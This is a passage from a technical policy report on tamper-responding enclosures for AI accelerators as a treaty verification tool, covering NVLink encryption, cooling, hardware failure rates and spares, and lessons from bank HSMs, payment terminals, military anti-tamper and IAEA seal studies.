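If the operator connects a fourth accelerator, D, to the same cable, D receives only unreadable data. It can't join the cluster unless the guarantee processors admit it. A treaty could use this to limit the number of accelerators in a training run. Using an outside authority could also let the other parties learn the layout of each cluster before work started. A state may not want to give rivals that much influence over its data centres, and the local table avoids this. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the manufacture of the devices should publish its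 own copy of the table, so that anyone can compare the copies and have reason to trust the table.

The protocol has a weakness if an attacker gets into one enclosure. AI workloads often send the same data to many devices, so A uses one session key for both B and C. An attacker who opened B could use that key to read what A sends to C, or to send C false data that appears to come from A. Petrie and Aarne propose that A occasionally sign a digest of its past messages with its private key, which B doesn't have. This would expose the false data, though only after C had received it, and would not prevent the eavesdropping.

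The NVLink switches in the Vera Rubin rack combine results from several GPUs while the data is in transit, which they can't do while it is encrypted. They would have to decrypt it, so they would need their own enclosures and guarantee processors. Sealing each tray separately would then mean sealing the nine switch trays as well as the 18 compute trays, or giving up this feature and some speed.

### What Nvidia's racks already encrypt

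Nvidia has been adding link encryption for commercial reasons. In 2025, when it released a mode protecting eight H100 or H200 GPUs together, it removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. The next generation restored the encryption, which Nvidia describes as covering up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs. The first NVL72 racks used the Grace CPU, and Nvidia's comparison of Grace with the newer Vera CPU lists confidential computing as not available on Grace.

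Nvidia's technical description of the Vera Rubin rack lists encryption on:

- NVLink, between GPUs
- NVLink-C2C, between CPUs and GPUs and between CPUs
- PCIe, between processors and other devices

The network cards also have circuits for encrypting traffic between racks. Nvidia claims "near-native performance" for the whole arrangement, which is plausible with dedicated circuits, but the claim is the vendor's own. Support for the hardware is lagging behind its production. By August 2026 Nvidia said the rack was ramping into full production, but Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing company, still listed support for it as "expected" in a list dated 21 October.

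If the rack works as described, treaty designers will not have to invent fast link encryption, but they would still have to change who controls it. Nvidia designed the system to protect a customer's data from the company running the data centre. Its documentation describes an arrangement for AI labs with dedicated machines in which the infrastructure owner is untrusted but the customer's own software and administrators are still trusted. Under a treaty, those administrators may work for the state under inspection. The parties would want the guarantee processors to control the exchange of keys, which probably requires Nvidia's help.

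Encryption can also interfere with a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that Nvidia's confidential computing blocked outside devices from reading a GPU's memory directly. A retrofitted guarantee processor would need that access to monitor what the accelerator was doing.

### Getting the heat out

A B200 chip produces 1,200 watts of heat, so a tray of four produces 4.8 kilowatts and a rack of 72 produces more than 86 kilowatts, not counting the CPUs and switches. The Vera Rubin rack uses liquid cooling. Coolant enters at 45 °C and flows through cold plates, metal blocks pressed against the chips. An enclosure has to let the heat out without giving an attacker a way in, and Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this.

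The wall could pass between the chip and the cold plate. It would then have to conduct heat extremely well. The temperature difference across a layer is

ΔT = *P* × *t* ÷ (*k* × *A*)

where *P* is the heat flow, *t* the thickness, *k* the material's thermal conductivity and *A* the area. Suppose 1,200 watts flow evenly through 16 square centimetres. The mesh cover that Immler and colleagues built is 0.24 mm thick. A layer of ordinary plastic that thick, with a conductivity of about 0.3 watts per metre-kelvin, would make the chip 600 K hotter than the cold plate. Even a plastic film a tenth as thick would add 60 K, which with 45 °C coolant puts the chip above 105 °C. Silicon conducts heat about 500 times better, so 0.24 mm of it would add only about 1.2 K. A barrier in this position would therefore have to be mostly silicon or metal, with very little insulation around its sensing tracks. The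 meshes that protect cryptographic modules would not work there.

Another option is to enclose the cold plate as well and run the coolant pipes through the wall. Designers could then use an ordinary mesh elsewhere, but the pipes need large holes. Removing 4.8 kilowatts with water that warms by 10 K takes about 7 litres a minute, which needs an inlet and an outlet each roughly a centimetre wide. Immler and colleagues designed their cover to detect a drill only 0.3 mm wide. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the opening with a porous layer that blocks any straight path for a tool. For air-cooled servers, this could be a metal-coated foam, with radio sensors monitoring its shape. In a liquid-cooled server, the layer would also resist the flow of coolant, which Nvidia nearly doubled in the Vera Rubin rack compared with its predecessor.

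The coolant could instead circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to the building's coolant through a heat exchanger in the wall. Heat would then cross solid metal, and no pipe would lead inside. This looks like the best design for security, but it needs a pump inside the wall, and a pump failure or a leak would shut down every accelerator in the enclosure. The exchanger also needs the building's coolant to be colder than the coolant inside. If the difference is 5 K, either the chips run 5 K hotter or the building has to supply coolant at 40 °C instead of 45 °C, which reduces the energy saving from warm-water cooling.

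None of these designs requires new physics, and tray or rack enclosures have room for the second and third. Someone would still have to show that one of them works at full load without weakening the tamper detection.

### How often something breaks

Petrie and Aarne would prefer an enclosure that nobody can open after the factory closes it. Whether this is realistic depends on how often the hardware inside fails. If each accelerator fails at a rate *r* per year, an enclosure with *n* accelerators has *n* × *r* failures a year on average. At an assumed rate of 5%, a tray of four would average 0.2 failures a year, or one every five years. A rack of 72 would average 3.6, with only about a 2.5% chance of a year without a failure.

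The best-known public figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recounts that the job suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs, or about 17 interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs. Not every interruption requires a repair, since some come from software or the network and others go away when the operator restarts the job.

*Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, separates those that a restart fixes from those where the hardware needs a reset, repair or replacement. It cites data from 19 large jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs, where restarting resolved 73%. If the same shares applied to Meta's job, between 5% and 13% of GPUs a year would have a failure that a restart could not fix. The number of repairs should be lower, because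 some of these failures would need only a reset, which doesn't require opening anything.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) gives newer data on where faults occur, from a larger job that used about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of interruptions. The GPUs' high-bandwidth memory accounted for 155 interruptions, or 22.9% of the total, and faulty GPU computation for another 50. With smaller categories included, about 32% of interruptions came from the GPU or its memory. The paper's failure counts do not translate directly into an annual rate, but applying the 32% to Meta's 17% would give about 5.5% a year. This is only a rough check, because the two figures come from different jobs.

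| Failures per accelerator per year | Tray of 4 | Rack of 72 | 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (assumption) | 0.2 a year | 3.6 a year | 14 a day |
| 5% (Llama 3, restarts fix 73%) | 0.2 a year | 3.4 a year | 13 a day |
| 13% (Llama 3, restarts fix 22.7%) | 0.5 a year | 9.6 a year | 37 a day |
| 17% (every Llama 3 interruption) | 0.7 a year | 12 a year | 47 a day |

The assumed 5% is therefore reasonable, though perhaps optimistic for a whole tray, which also contains CPUs, network cards and cooling parts. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many failures requiring vendor repair. If the rate is per eight-GPU server, it amounts to 3–7.5% per GPU a year. If it is per GPU, it amounts to 24–60% a year, and sealing even a tray would be hard to justify.

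It is hard to tell whether newer hardware will be more reliable. *Leto* cites a production study in which H100s with 96 GB of memory had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s with 40 GB. Rubin GPUs have up to 288 GB. But newer chips are better at confining an error to one process, so a restart fixes more failures. Nvidia also says Rubin GPUs can test themselves while running and repair faults in their SRAM, the small, fast memory on the chip. SRAM caused only 1.2% of interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job, so this repair would have prevented few of them.

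Operators can remove some weak hardware before sealing the enclosure. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose daily failure rate fell from 2% to 0.1% after the team dealt with recurring faults and excluded unreliable machines. Running every tray hard for several weeks before sealing should catch many early failures in the same way. It won't catch every failure, since even 0.1% a day adds up to more than a third over a year.

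### Spares and supervised repair

An enclosure can stay closed after a failure if it has more accelerators than it needs. Solid-state drives work this way, with spare memory regions that replace worn-out ones. Suppose a sealed rack uses 64 of its 72 GPUs and keeps eight as spares. At a failure rate of 5% a year, it has about a 99% chance of still having 64 working GPUs after one year. At 13%, the chance is below half. Data centres keep accelerators for several years, and after four years at 5%, the rack would have lost about 13 GPUs on average, so eight spares would not be enough.

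How easily spare chips can take over from dead ones also depends on the network. Petrie and Aarne expect spares to be easier to use in an NVL72, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in Google's TPU clusters, where the chips form a grid and a dead one blocks routes between its neighbours. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin rack can keep running with trays missing and route traffic around an offline switch. Nvidia added these features to make replacement easier, but they would also let a sealed rack tolerate dead parts.

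Operators could leave sealed trays in place as their accelerators failed. If 5% of accelerators failed each year, 81% would still work after four years. But only 44% of trays would have all four accelerators working, so if one failure disabled a whole tray, more than half the fleet would be out of use. Designers would have to make sure that when one accelerator failed, the other three could keep working.

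Replacing the whole tray looks more practical. Technicians already pull trays out of the rack for service. They could remove a failed tray without opening it and slide in a sealed spare, and the guarantee processors would admit the new device to the cluster. Three healthy accelerators would leave with the failed one, which adds to the cost of spares, but nobody would have to open an enclosure in the data centre. Swapping a sealed rack would mean moving 72 GPUs because one had failed. Easier repair is therefore a strong argument for sealing each tray in an NVL72, despite the extra work of protecting NVLink.

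The failed trays would then go to a workshop where both sides could watch the repair. Petrie and Aarne call for structured access procedures that stop a state from using maintenance to disguise tampering, but leave the details to future work. At a minimum, inspectors would have to examine the enclosure before anyone opened it, because opening it destroys evidence of earlier tampering. The device would have to erase its keys and any stored model data to protect the owner's secrets. After the repair, the workshop would have to close the enclosure, record new reference measurements and register new keys.

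A state could also report failures that never happened, to get more opportunities to work on the devices. This would be hard to detect from the number of reports alone. Published data are consistent with anywhere from about 5,000 to 13,000 failures a year in a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, so a few thousand false reports might not stand out. Inspectors could test each tray to confirm the fault, but the state could break a working chip on purpose. The parties could avoid the problem by destroying failed trays instead of repairing them, but that would mean scrapping three good accelerators for nearly every bad one.

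## How well proven are enclosures in payment and banking hardware?

Banks have relied on sealed computers for decades, and their experience is the best public evidence of how enclosures perform in ordinary use. Their hardware security modules (HSMs) hold the cryptographic keys used for tasks such as checking customers' PINs. Researchers have extracted keys from HSMs and captured PINs from certified payment terminals, but in the best-documented cases they got around the tamper detection without having to defeat it. This is a good record, but it comes from small devices that produce little heat and whose owners mostly want the protection.

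### From the IBM 4758 to the 4770

IBM's current HSMs descend from the 4758, a server card containing a complete small computer. In 1998 it became the first device to reach the highest level of FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1999), written by two of the card's designers, describes its construction. IBM wrapped the electronics in flexible sheets of sensing conductors and brought a thin flat cable out between the folds so that the wrapping had no holes. It then set the package in resin and added a grounded metal shield, which reduced the radio emissions an eavesdropper could pick up. The conductors were non-metallic and closely resembled the resin, so an attacker would struggle to find and isolate one.

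Other sensors responded to extreme temperatures, abnormal voltages and radiation. Any alarm erased the card's battery-backed memory. At the factory, each card generated its own key pair and IBM certified the public key, so the card could later sign a statement of what software it was running. This early form of attestation depended on the enclosure to erase the private key if someone broke in.

IBM (2009) based the security policy of the next model, the 4764, on the 4758's. The 4765 reached Level 4 in 2011, according to Cryptsoft's mirror of records from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 4767, 4769 and 4770 followed, also at Level 4. NIST's *Certificate #3164* describes the 4767 as an evolution of earlier generations. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) describes the 4770 as a PCIe card that runs its software inside a "secured tamper responding hardware boundary".

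IBM also sold versions with weaker protection. Cryptsoft's *Certificate 117* shows that the 4758-023 met Level 4 for its design and interfaces but only Level 3 for physical security. A module's overall level is its lowest in any area, so this version was a Level 3 device.

Much less is public about the newer enclosures. Petrie and Aarne found little information on the tamper protection of IBM's devices or those of Private Machines, a smaller American manufacturer, and suspect that both companies rely partly on secrecy. A bank can accept that secrecy if it trusts the manufacturer, but a state would find it harder to accept from a rival's supplier.

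### What the standards require

The current version of the US standard, FIPS 140-3, follows the international standard ISO/IEC 19790 and is the only version open to new submissions, according to the consultancy Encryption Consulting. Levels 1 and 2 require little more than sound components and visible evidence of any tampering.

At Level 3, a module needs a hard enclosure or coating that an attacker can't remove without a high risk of wrecking the device. If it has a cover or door, opening it must erase the keys. But the module doesn't have to detect a drill coming through a solid wall. Level 4 requires a tamper-detecting envelope on every side, and the module must immediately erase any unprotected keys if someone cuts, drills, grinds, burns or dissolves the envelope. A Level 4 module must also shut down or erase its keys if the temperature or voltage leaves the normal range. At Level 3,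 a manufacturer can instead show by testing that extreme conditions don't compromise the module.

Level 4 is therefore the relevant starting point for resisting an owner with unlimited access and time. But it requires only that the device erase its secrets, which would not stop an accelerator from training models.

The payment card companies set separate rules through the PCI Security Standards Council. Its rules for HSMs and for payment terminals both require a device to detect intrusion, erase its secrets and stop working. They also cover manufacture, shipping and key loading, since a criminal could otherwise modify a terminal before the shop received it. The council can approve an HSM for use only in controlled environments, such as a guarded data centre, but under a treaty the guards might work for the attacker.

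### How laboratories test

To get a FIPS certificate, a manufacturer hires an accredited private laboratory. The laboratory compares the design documents with the requirements, runs the prescribed tests on sample devices, and sends a report to NIST and its Canadian partner agency for review. The laboratory atsec tested the 4770, for example. The result is a pass at a certain level, with no estimate of what a successful attack would cost.

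PCI's method comes closer to such an estimate. Laboratories score possible attacks by adding points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, sample devices, equipment and parts each one needs. Recent terminal rules require an attack on the protected PIN-handling parts to score at least 26 points, with at least 13 from exploitation, which means carrying out the attack on a device after working out how to do it. For the smart-card reader, the thresholds are 20 and 10.

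This division is useful for thinking about a treaty because a state attacking thousands of identical trays would have to work out the method only once, so the difficulty of repeating it would matter more than the total score. PCI also sets its thresholds with criminals in mind. An enclosure that scores 26 passes the test, but it may or may not resist an attack by a national laboratory.

### What a certificate leaves open

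A FIPS certificate covers the protection of sensitive government information. The US National Security Agency runs a separate approval process for classified information. Level 4 is therefore the top of the public scale, but it may be well below the strongest protection that governments use.

The certificate also covers only the attacks for which the standard sets tests. The 4770's certificate lists "Mitigation of Other Attacks" as "N/A". Under FIPS 140-2, the version that applied to the 4770, this category included attacks such as working out a key from changes in a chip's power consumption. IBM may well have defended against these, but the certificate doesn't assure buyers that it did. A security policy for one of IBM's Level 4 coprocessors, archived by the sec-certs project, includes a promise to protect secrets against "foreseeable physical or logical attacks", but a state could afford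 to develop attacks that a commercial laboratory didn't foresee.

Certification also doesn't cover reliability. NIST (2021) attaches a notice to its certificates that "no reliability test has been performed". A laboratory can show that a few samples erase their keys when someone drills into them, but not that 25,000 units will run for four years without a false alarm. The notice also limits the certificate to the exact version that passed, so a change to the hardware or firmware can require more work with the laboratory.

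Petrie and Aarne report that nobody has publicly broken the Level 4 devices sold today, but say it is unclear how well these would withstand state-backed attackers. The lack of public breaks shows that the enclosures are hard to defeat, at least for people who publish their attacks, but a state that defeated one would have good reason to keep it secret.

### Level 4 devices after September 2026

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a Level 4 rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. These probably included the IBM 4770, the IBM 4769 and Private Machines' ENFORCER R1. sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* lists the 4769 at Level 4. All three devices held certificates under the older FIPS 140-2, and NIST had announced that it would move all such certificates to a historical list after 21 September 2026.

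In mid-November 2026, NIST's active list contained 754 certificates, and none of the named modules was an IBM coprocessor from the 4758's line. Two hardware entries had no name, so this isn't quite conclusive. Private Machines was back on the list with the ENFORCER R2, which NIST validated on 9 November. The list doesn't show levels, so it isn't enough on its own to establish whether the R2 reached Level 4 like its predecessor, or how many Level 4 devices are now on sale.

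The retirement doesn't mean that anyone found a flaw in the older devices. The IBM 4770, for example, did not become easier to drill into on 22 September. Allison explains in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that modules with historical certificates keep running, but US agencies should not include them in new purchases.

Certification is slow, however. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2025), the R2 was awaiting review in September 2025, 14 months before it received its certificate. Nvidia's H100 accelerator received its FIPS 140-3 certificate in July 2026, more than four years after Nvidia announced the chip and after two newer generations had appeared. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* gives the H100's rating as Level 2, which doesn't require any response to tampering. If every new accelerator enclosure took this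 long to certify, the parties to a treaty would often be certifying hardware that was no longer at the frontier. They could instead certify a standard enclosure once and reuse it, provided that changing the accelerator inside didn't require recertification.

### Keys and PINs lost without defeating the tamper detection

Petrie and Aarne mention in a footnote that someone broke an older IBM coprocessor. They probably mean the attack that Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University published in 2001, which extracted keys from an IBM 4758. The attack used the software interface and left the enclosure intact.

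The 4758 in that attack ran IBM's standard banking software, which let several employees each enter part of a key so that none of them knew the whole. Bond and Clayton found that one employee with permission to combine key parts could misuse this feature to create about 16,000 related keys and encrypt the same known data under each. The card's older encryption method, DES, had 2⁵⁶ possible keys. Searching for any of the 16,000 (about 2¹⁴) rather than a specific one cut the expected work to around 2⁴² guesses, which took a $995 circuit board about two days. With the key it found, the attacker could exploit another weakness in the software to make the card export its more valuable keys. The attacker needed access to the card for about 20 minutes in total. IBM corrected the software in early 2002.

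The top-level certificate didn't cover this software. NIST had validated the hardware and the basic start-up code, called Miniboot, and banks then installed their applications on top. The attack defeated a device sold mainly on its enclosure, but it isn't evidence against the enclosure itself. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune, then at the security company Ledger, also used software flaws to extract all the secrets from another manufacturer's HSM, and found that they could install altered firmware on it.

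A guarantee processor would face the same danger. Its owner could send it any sequence of valid requests for years, looking for a combination its designers had overlooked. Since flexHEG is meant to accept updates to its rules, the update process needs as much scrutiny as the enclosure.

A failure in payment terminals is closer to the problem treaty designers face in protecting interconnect. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson, 2008) examined two certified terminal models widely used in Britain. Both had tamper detection around their most sensitive parts, but the connection between the customer's card and the terminal's processor carried unencrypted account details and PINs. The researchers could tap this connection with simple tools without setting off an alarm. A criminal could use the data to make a magnetic-stripe copy of the card.

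In May 2006, the BBC reported that Shell had suspended PIN payments at about 600 British petrol stations after criminals stole more than £1 million in a fraud involving tampered terminals.

Drimer and his colleagues blamed the certification process as well as the designs. Manufacturers chose and paid the laboratories, and the evaluation reports were secret, so outsiders couldn't find out how a terminal with an exposed data line had passed. Each protective part may have met its own requirement even though the terminal as a whole was insecure. An accelerator tray has many more connections than a terminal, and an evaluator would have to trace each one from end to end.

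### From a card to an accelerator tray

The table compares an HSM card with a sealed tray of four accelerators. The HSM's size, heat and data rate are approximate figures for a short PCIe card, and the tray's volume assumes a case 4.4 cm high, 44 cm wide and 77 cm deep.

| | HSM card | Accelerator tray |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 0.4 litres | About 15 litres |
| Heat | About 25 W | 4,800 W from four B200 chips |
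| Data crossing the wall | A few GB/s at most | 14,400 GB/s over NVLink with four Rubin GPUs |
| Repair | Replace the card and restore keys from a backup | Replace the tray, then repair it under supervision or scrap it |
| Units deployed | No reliable public count | 25,000 for 100,000 accelerators |
| Value of one breach | Possibly the keys behind a bank's cards and PINs | False reports from four accelerators, or a stolen model |

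Heat is the clearest obstacle. If all the heat passed evenly through 3 mm of resin and mesh covering the whole surface, with the thermal conductivity of ordinary plastic (0.3 watts per metre-kelvin), the HSM would give off about 520 watts per square metre of surface and its inside would be only about 5 K warmer. The tray would give off about 6,100 watts per square metre, making its inside about 61 K warmer. In practice, the heat would also concentrate around the four chips.

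Private Machines has gone somewhat beyond the card. NIST's *Certificate #3932* describes the ENFORCER R1 as a Level 4 enclosure that immediately erases its secrets if someone tampers with it. On HashiCorp's *Private Machines* page, the company describes a related product, the ENFORCER SRX1, as the first Level 4 certified server ready for use in the cloud. The four hardware versions listed in sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1* have names that match Supermicro's lines of compact server boards, whose processors typically draw about 100 watts or less. If the enclosure surrounds these boards, Level 4 protection already works around a small general-purpose server, but it would have to handle nearly 50 times as much heat for an accelerator tray.

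Much of the existing technology should transfer:

- tamper-sensing meshes and sensors for temperature, voltage and radiation
- battery-backed memory that an alarm can erase
- keys that the device generates inside the enclosure and the manufacturer certifies
- procedures for shipping armed devices and replacing them without opening them
- laboratories with experience of attacking enclosures

Manufacturers also have some experience with owners who might want to cheat. NIST's list includes postal security devices from Pitney Bowes and Quadient, which keep customers from printing postage they haven't paid for, and a media block from Christie, which protects films inside a cinema's own projector. These devices are closer to the treaty problem than a bank's HSM is, although few cinemas would spend millions of dollars to copy a film.

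The cooling system and the openings for coolant and cables need new designs and tests for attacks through them. A mechanism that disables the accelerators also needs a new design if the treaty requires enforcement. Reliability needs separate work because a treaty's parties could not recover from a false alarm as easily as a bank, which can restore its keys to a spare card.

Evaluation would also have to change, because a commercial laboratory tests a few samples for a manufacturer that wants to pass. For a treaty, the other parties would want their own specialists to attack finished trays, with full knowledge of the design and enough units to learn from failed attempts. The specialists would need to measure how long the first break-in took, and also the second and the hundredth.

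## What do weapons and nuclear inspections show about seals and enclosures?

Weapons makers and nuclear inspectors have had to protect equipment from states, whereas most payment hardware only has to resist criminals. Military engineers expect an enemy to capture some of their equipment and take it apart. Nuclear inspectors leave seals and cameras for months inside buildings owned by the state they are inspecting. Almost nothing is public about how well the military protections work. Much more is public about seals, including a series of studies in which one American team defeated every seal it examined.

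### Equipment that an enemy may capture

The US military calls these protections anti-tamper. The US Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), a policy directive last amended in 2020, defines them as engineering intended to "prevent or delay" the exploitation of critical information in weapons systems. For example, someone who obtained a radar could copy it, alter it or work out how to evade it. The directive also covers exports, because a foreign buyer owns the radar and can keep it in a laboratory for years, much like a state that owns sealed accelerators.

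Under the directive, an Under Secretary of Defense oversees anti-tamper for the whole department. The Air Force writes the technical guidance and must confirm that a system meets the requirements before export. Each service must also arrange an evaluation independent of the programme that built the system. This is better than the arrangement for payment terminals, where manufacturers chose and paid the laboratories. However, the directive contains no test results, and even the paperwork is restricted. The Defense Acquisition University's guide, *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, tells programme staff to request the format of an anti-tamper plan through a website that requires a military access card.

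Delaying an enemy can be enough to protect a weapon. If an enemy needs ten years to understand a captured radar, the US may have replaced it by then. Similarly, an enclosure that enforces a treaty would only have to resist tampering while its accelerators remained useful, but every enclosure would have to last that long.

The US also fits coded locks, called permissive action links, to nuclear weapons. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in NATO countries through National Security Action Memorandum 160. The locks are meant to prevent anyone without the right code from arming the weapon, and later versions lock out anyone who enters too many wrong codes. Because they have to stop a thief from using the weapon at all, they are the closest military precedent for an enclosure that disables an accelerator.

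Soldiers guard nuclear weapons, so the lock on a weapon may only need to hold until they can recover or destroy a stolen one, whereas nobody would come to recover an accelerator from its owner. Official accounts describe the locks in general terms, and no public results show how long one would withstand an attack by a state's weapons laboratory.

### Seals and cameras in someone else's building

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. In *Nuclear safeguards and security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) call this a "backwards security problem". The party that might cheat owns the material and the building, has a nation's resources, and can keep inspectors out much of the time. A treaty on AI would face the same problem.

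The IAEA relies heavily on seals. A seal doesn't stop anyone from opening a door, but it should show afterwards that someone did. The agency's standard one is a copper and brass button about the size of a coin, in use since the 1960s. The anthropologist Anna Weichselbraun, in *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises*, followed these seals through the agency:

1. A technician drips solder into the cap, scratches it by hand to create a unique pattern, and photographs it. The cap also has a six-digit serial number.
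2. An inspector loops a wire around, say, the handle of a vault, threads it through the base, knots it and snaps on the cap.
3. Up to three years later, an inspector removes the seal and takes it to Vienna.
4. Technicians cut it open, look for signs of tampering and compare the scratches with the photograph.

Each seal costs up to $40, but the materials cost only $3. Nearly all the money pays for the procedure around the seal.

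The results for metal seals come from Vienna, so an inspector may learn of a problem long after leaving the site. Other seals avoid this delay. Closing the COBRA seal randomly cuts some of the optical fibres in a bundle, creating a pattern that an inspector can check on site. The IAEA has also developed a new passive seal with a reader that immediately shows whether someone has tampered with the seal. The agency planned to expand its use from 2023 and eventually replace all the metal seals.

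Seals also protect the agency's own equipment, including its surveillance cameras. The cameras and the cabinets that hold other electronics stay in the facility between visits, so inspectors have to check the housings for signs that someone has opened and repaired them. Modern cameras sign their images digitally. This is close to the flexHEG arrangement, which puts a sensor and a signing key inside a tamper-evident box in the adversary's building. It shows that states will accept such boxes, but it is weaker evidence that the boxes are secure. In 2005, Johnston and colleagues found the tamper detection in many monitoring devices "absent or remarkably unsophisticated", though newer cameras may well be better.

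### What happens when a seal is broken

A damaged seal isn't treated as proof of cheating. The technicians in Vienna give each seal a code for any fault they find. A badly tied knot may be harmless, but a slip knot means someone could have removed the wire, so they mark the seal "unverified".

When a seal is no longer reliable, the inspector's response depends on what was behind it. If the seal protected a box of inspection equipment left overnight, resetting the equipment may be enough. If it protected a large amount of nuclear material, the inspector checks the camera footage, asks the operator what happened, and arranges an urgent return visit to recount everything that is no longer reliably sealed. One inspector told Weichselbraun that "everyone's trying to come up with a credible story".

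Iran openly removed IAEA seals three times between 2004 and 2006. In 2004, it took them off centrifuges it was developing to enrich uranium. The IAEA reported that its monitoring could no longer be considered effective, but the public reacted little. In August 2005, Iran removed seals from a uranium-conversion plant at Isfahan. The agency could still monitor the plant, but its board held an emergency meeting and in September found Iran in noncompliance. After Iran removed more seals at Natanz in January 2006, the board referred the case to the UN Security Council.

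Weichselbraun attributes the difference to the Paris Agreement of November 2004, in which Iran promised France, Germany and Britain that it would suspend this work. The later removals broke that promise, so they had much larger political consequences even when the inspectors lost less information. An AI treaty could reduce this uncertainty by stating in advance what would follow if a state opened its enclosures.

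The seals at Isfahan worked, since everyone knew that Iran had removed them. But 178 days passed between the report on 10 August that Iran had broken the remaining seals and the referral to the Security Council. For comparison, the interruption figures for Meta's Llama 3 run cover only 54 days of training. If a treaty's parties took as long to respond as they did to Iran, a state could openly break its seals and finish a large training run before they acted.

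### The Los Alamos seal studies

The best-known tests of seals come from the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. An early study, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, covered 79 designs. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reported on another 198 and described 289 attacks. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reported that the team had by then studied 244 designs in detail and developed 393 attacks. The team defeated all 244, from cheap mechanical seals to expensive electronic ones, with simple tools. At least 20 of the seals were in nuclear use somewhere in the world.

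In this work, defeating a seal means opening it and then closing or replacing it without being detected. Just cutting it off doesn't count. The figures below are for the fastest attack on each of the 244 designs by a well-practised person working alone.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
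| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

More expensive seals took only slightly longer to defeat. Each extra dollar added an average of 0.3 seconds, so at that rate a seal costing $100 more would take another 30 seconds to defeat.

The evidence behind these numbers is uneven. The team confirmed only 7% of the attacks, or about 28, in rigorous blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals. Another 7% passed less formal tests. For 22%, users or inspectors watched a demonstration and agreed that the attack would work, and for 30%, a briefing convinced users. The team judged the remaining 34% on its own experience. The times also leave out practice, and it often took much longer to become good at an attack than to think of it.

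Seal technicians at the IAEA consider the metal seal robust because nobody has defeated it. Weichselbraun quotes Johnston's objection that, by definition, nobody detects a defeated seal. Johnston is right that a clean record proves little. But his team's results are for seals alone, and the IAEA often combines seals with cameras and recounts. Los Alamos National Laboratory itself said that defeating one seal doesn't automatically mean a whole security programme has failed.

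### Improving the seals

Johnston estimated that 60% of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures, often a change in how people installed or inspected the seal. Another 27% had countermeasures that were feasible but harder. He also wanted inspectors to train on samples of attacked seals so they would know what to look for.

Johnston and colleagues thought that conventional seals had a more basic flaw. A seal has to preserve evidence that it was opened until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide the evidence or fit a counterfeit. The team proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which store secret information from the start and erase it when someone opens them. If the information is still there at the inspection, nobody has opened the seal.

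In the team's Time Trap prototype, the secret is a different code for every minute. When someone opens the container, the device displays the time and the code for that minute, then erases its means of producing later codes. Suppose an intruder opens it on Monday and an inspector returns on Thursday. The intruder can build a copy that displays Thursday's time, but the intruder doesn't know Thursday's code. The prototype's parts cost less than $8.

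An HSM that erases its keys and an enclosure that derives its key from a PUF both work on the same principle, so the Los Alamos results for conventional seals don't carry over directly to them. But an anti-evidence seal still needs a sensor that reliably detects the opening, and Johnston found that, as seals were then designed and used, expensive electronic ones were not substantially better than cheap mechanical ones.

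Replacing old designs is also important. White, Parada and colleagues (2024) point out in *Puck Passive Loop Seal* that the longer a design stays in use, the longer an adversary has to find and exploit a weakness. The IAEA has used its metal seal for more than 50 years. Reusing one certified enclosure for several generations of AI accelerators would save time and money, but it would also give states longer to study the design.

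White and colleagues' seal, the Puck, shows how hard it can be to develop a replacement. Its coloured contents turn black when air enters. They kept their colour for up to four days at 40 °C but darkened visibly at 55 °C and 70 °C. Even at room temperature, some seals darkened enough after three or four months to look tampered with. The team traced the fault to the soft plugs where the wire passes through the shell, and versions without plugs did not darken. One prototype supports few conclusions about other materials, but an accelerator enclosure also needs openings and may also get hot, since coolant enters a Vera Rubin rack at 45 °C and leaves it hotter. Designers would have to test the enclosure at high temperature for years, with the cables and pipes in place.

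### How far the comparison with AI goes

The number of devices is a problem. The IAEA verified 27,900 seals worldwide in 2021. A single fleet of 100,000 accelerators, sealed in trays of four, would have 25,000 enclosures, and a treaty might cover many such fleets. However, these enclosures would be at far fewer sites than the IAEA has to inspect. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. A treaty limited to the largest data centres might cover few enough sites to station inspectors permanently at each one.

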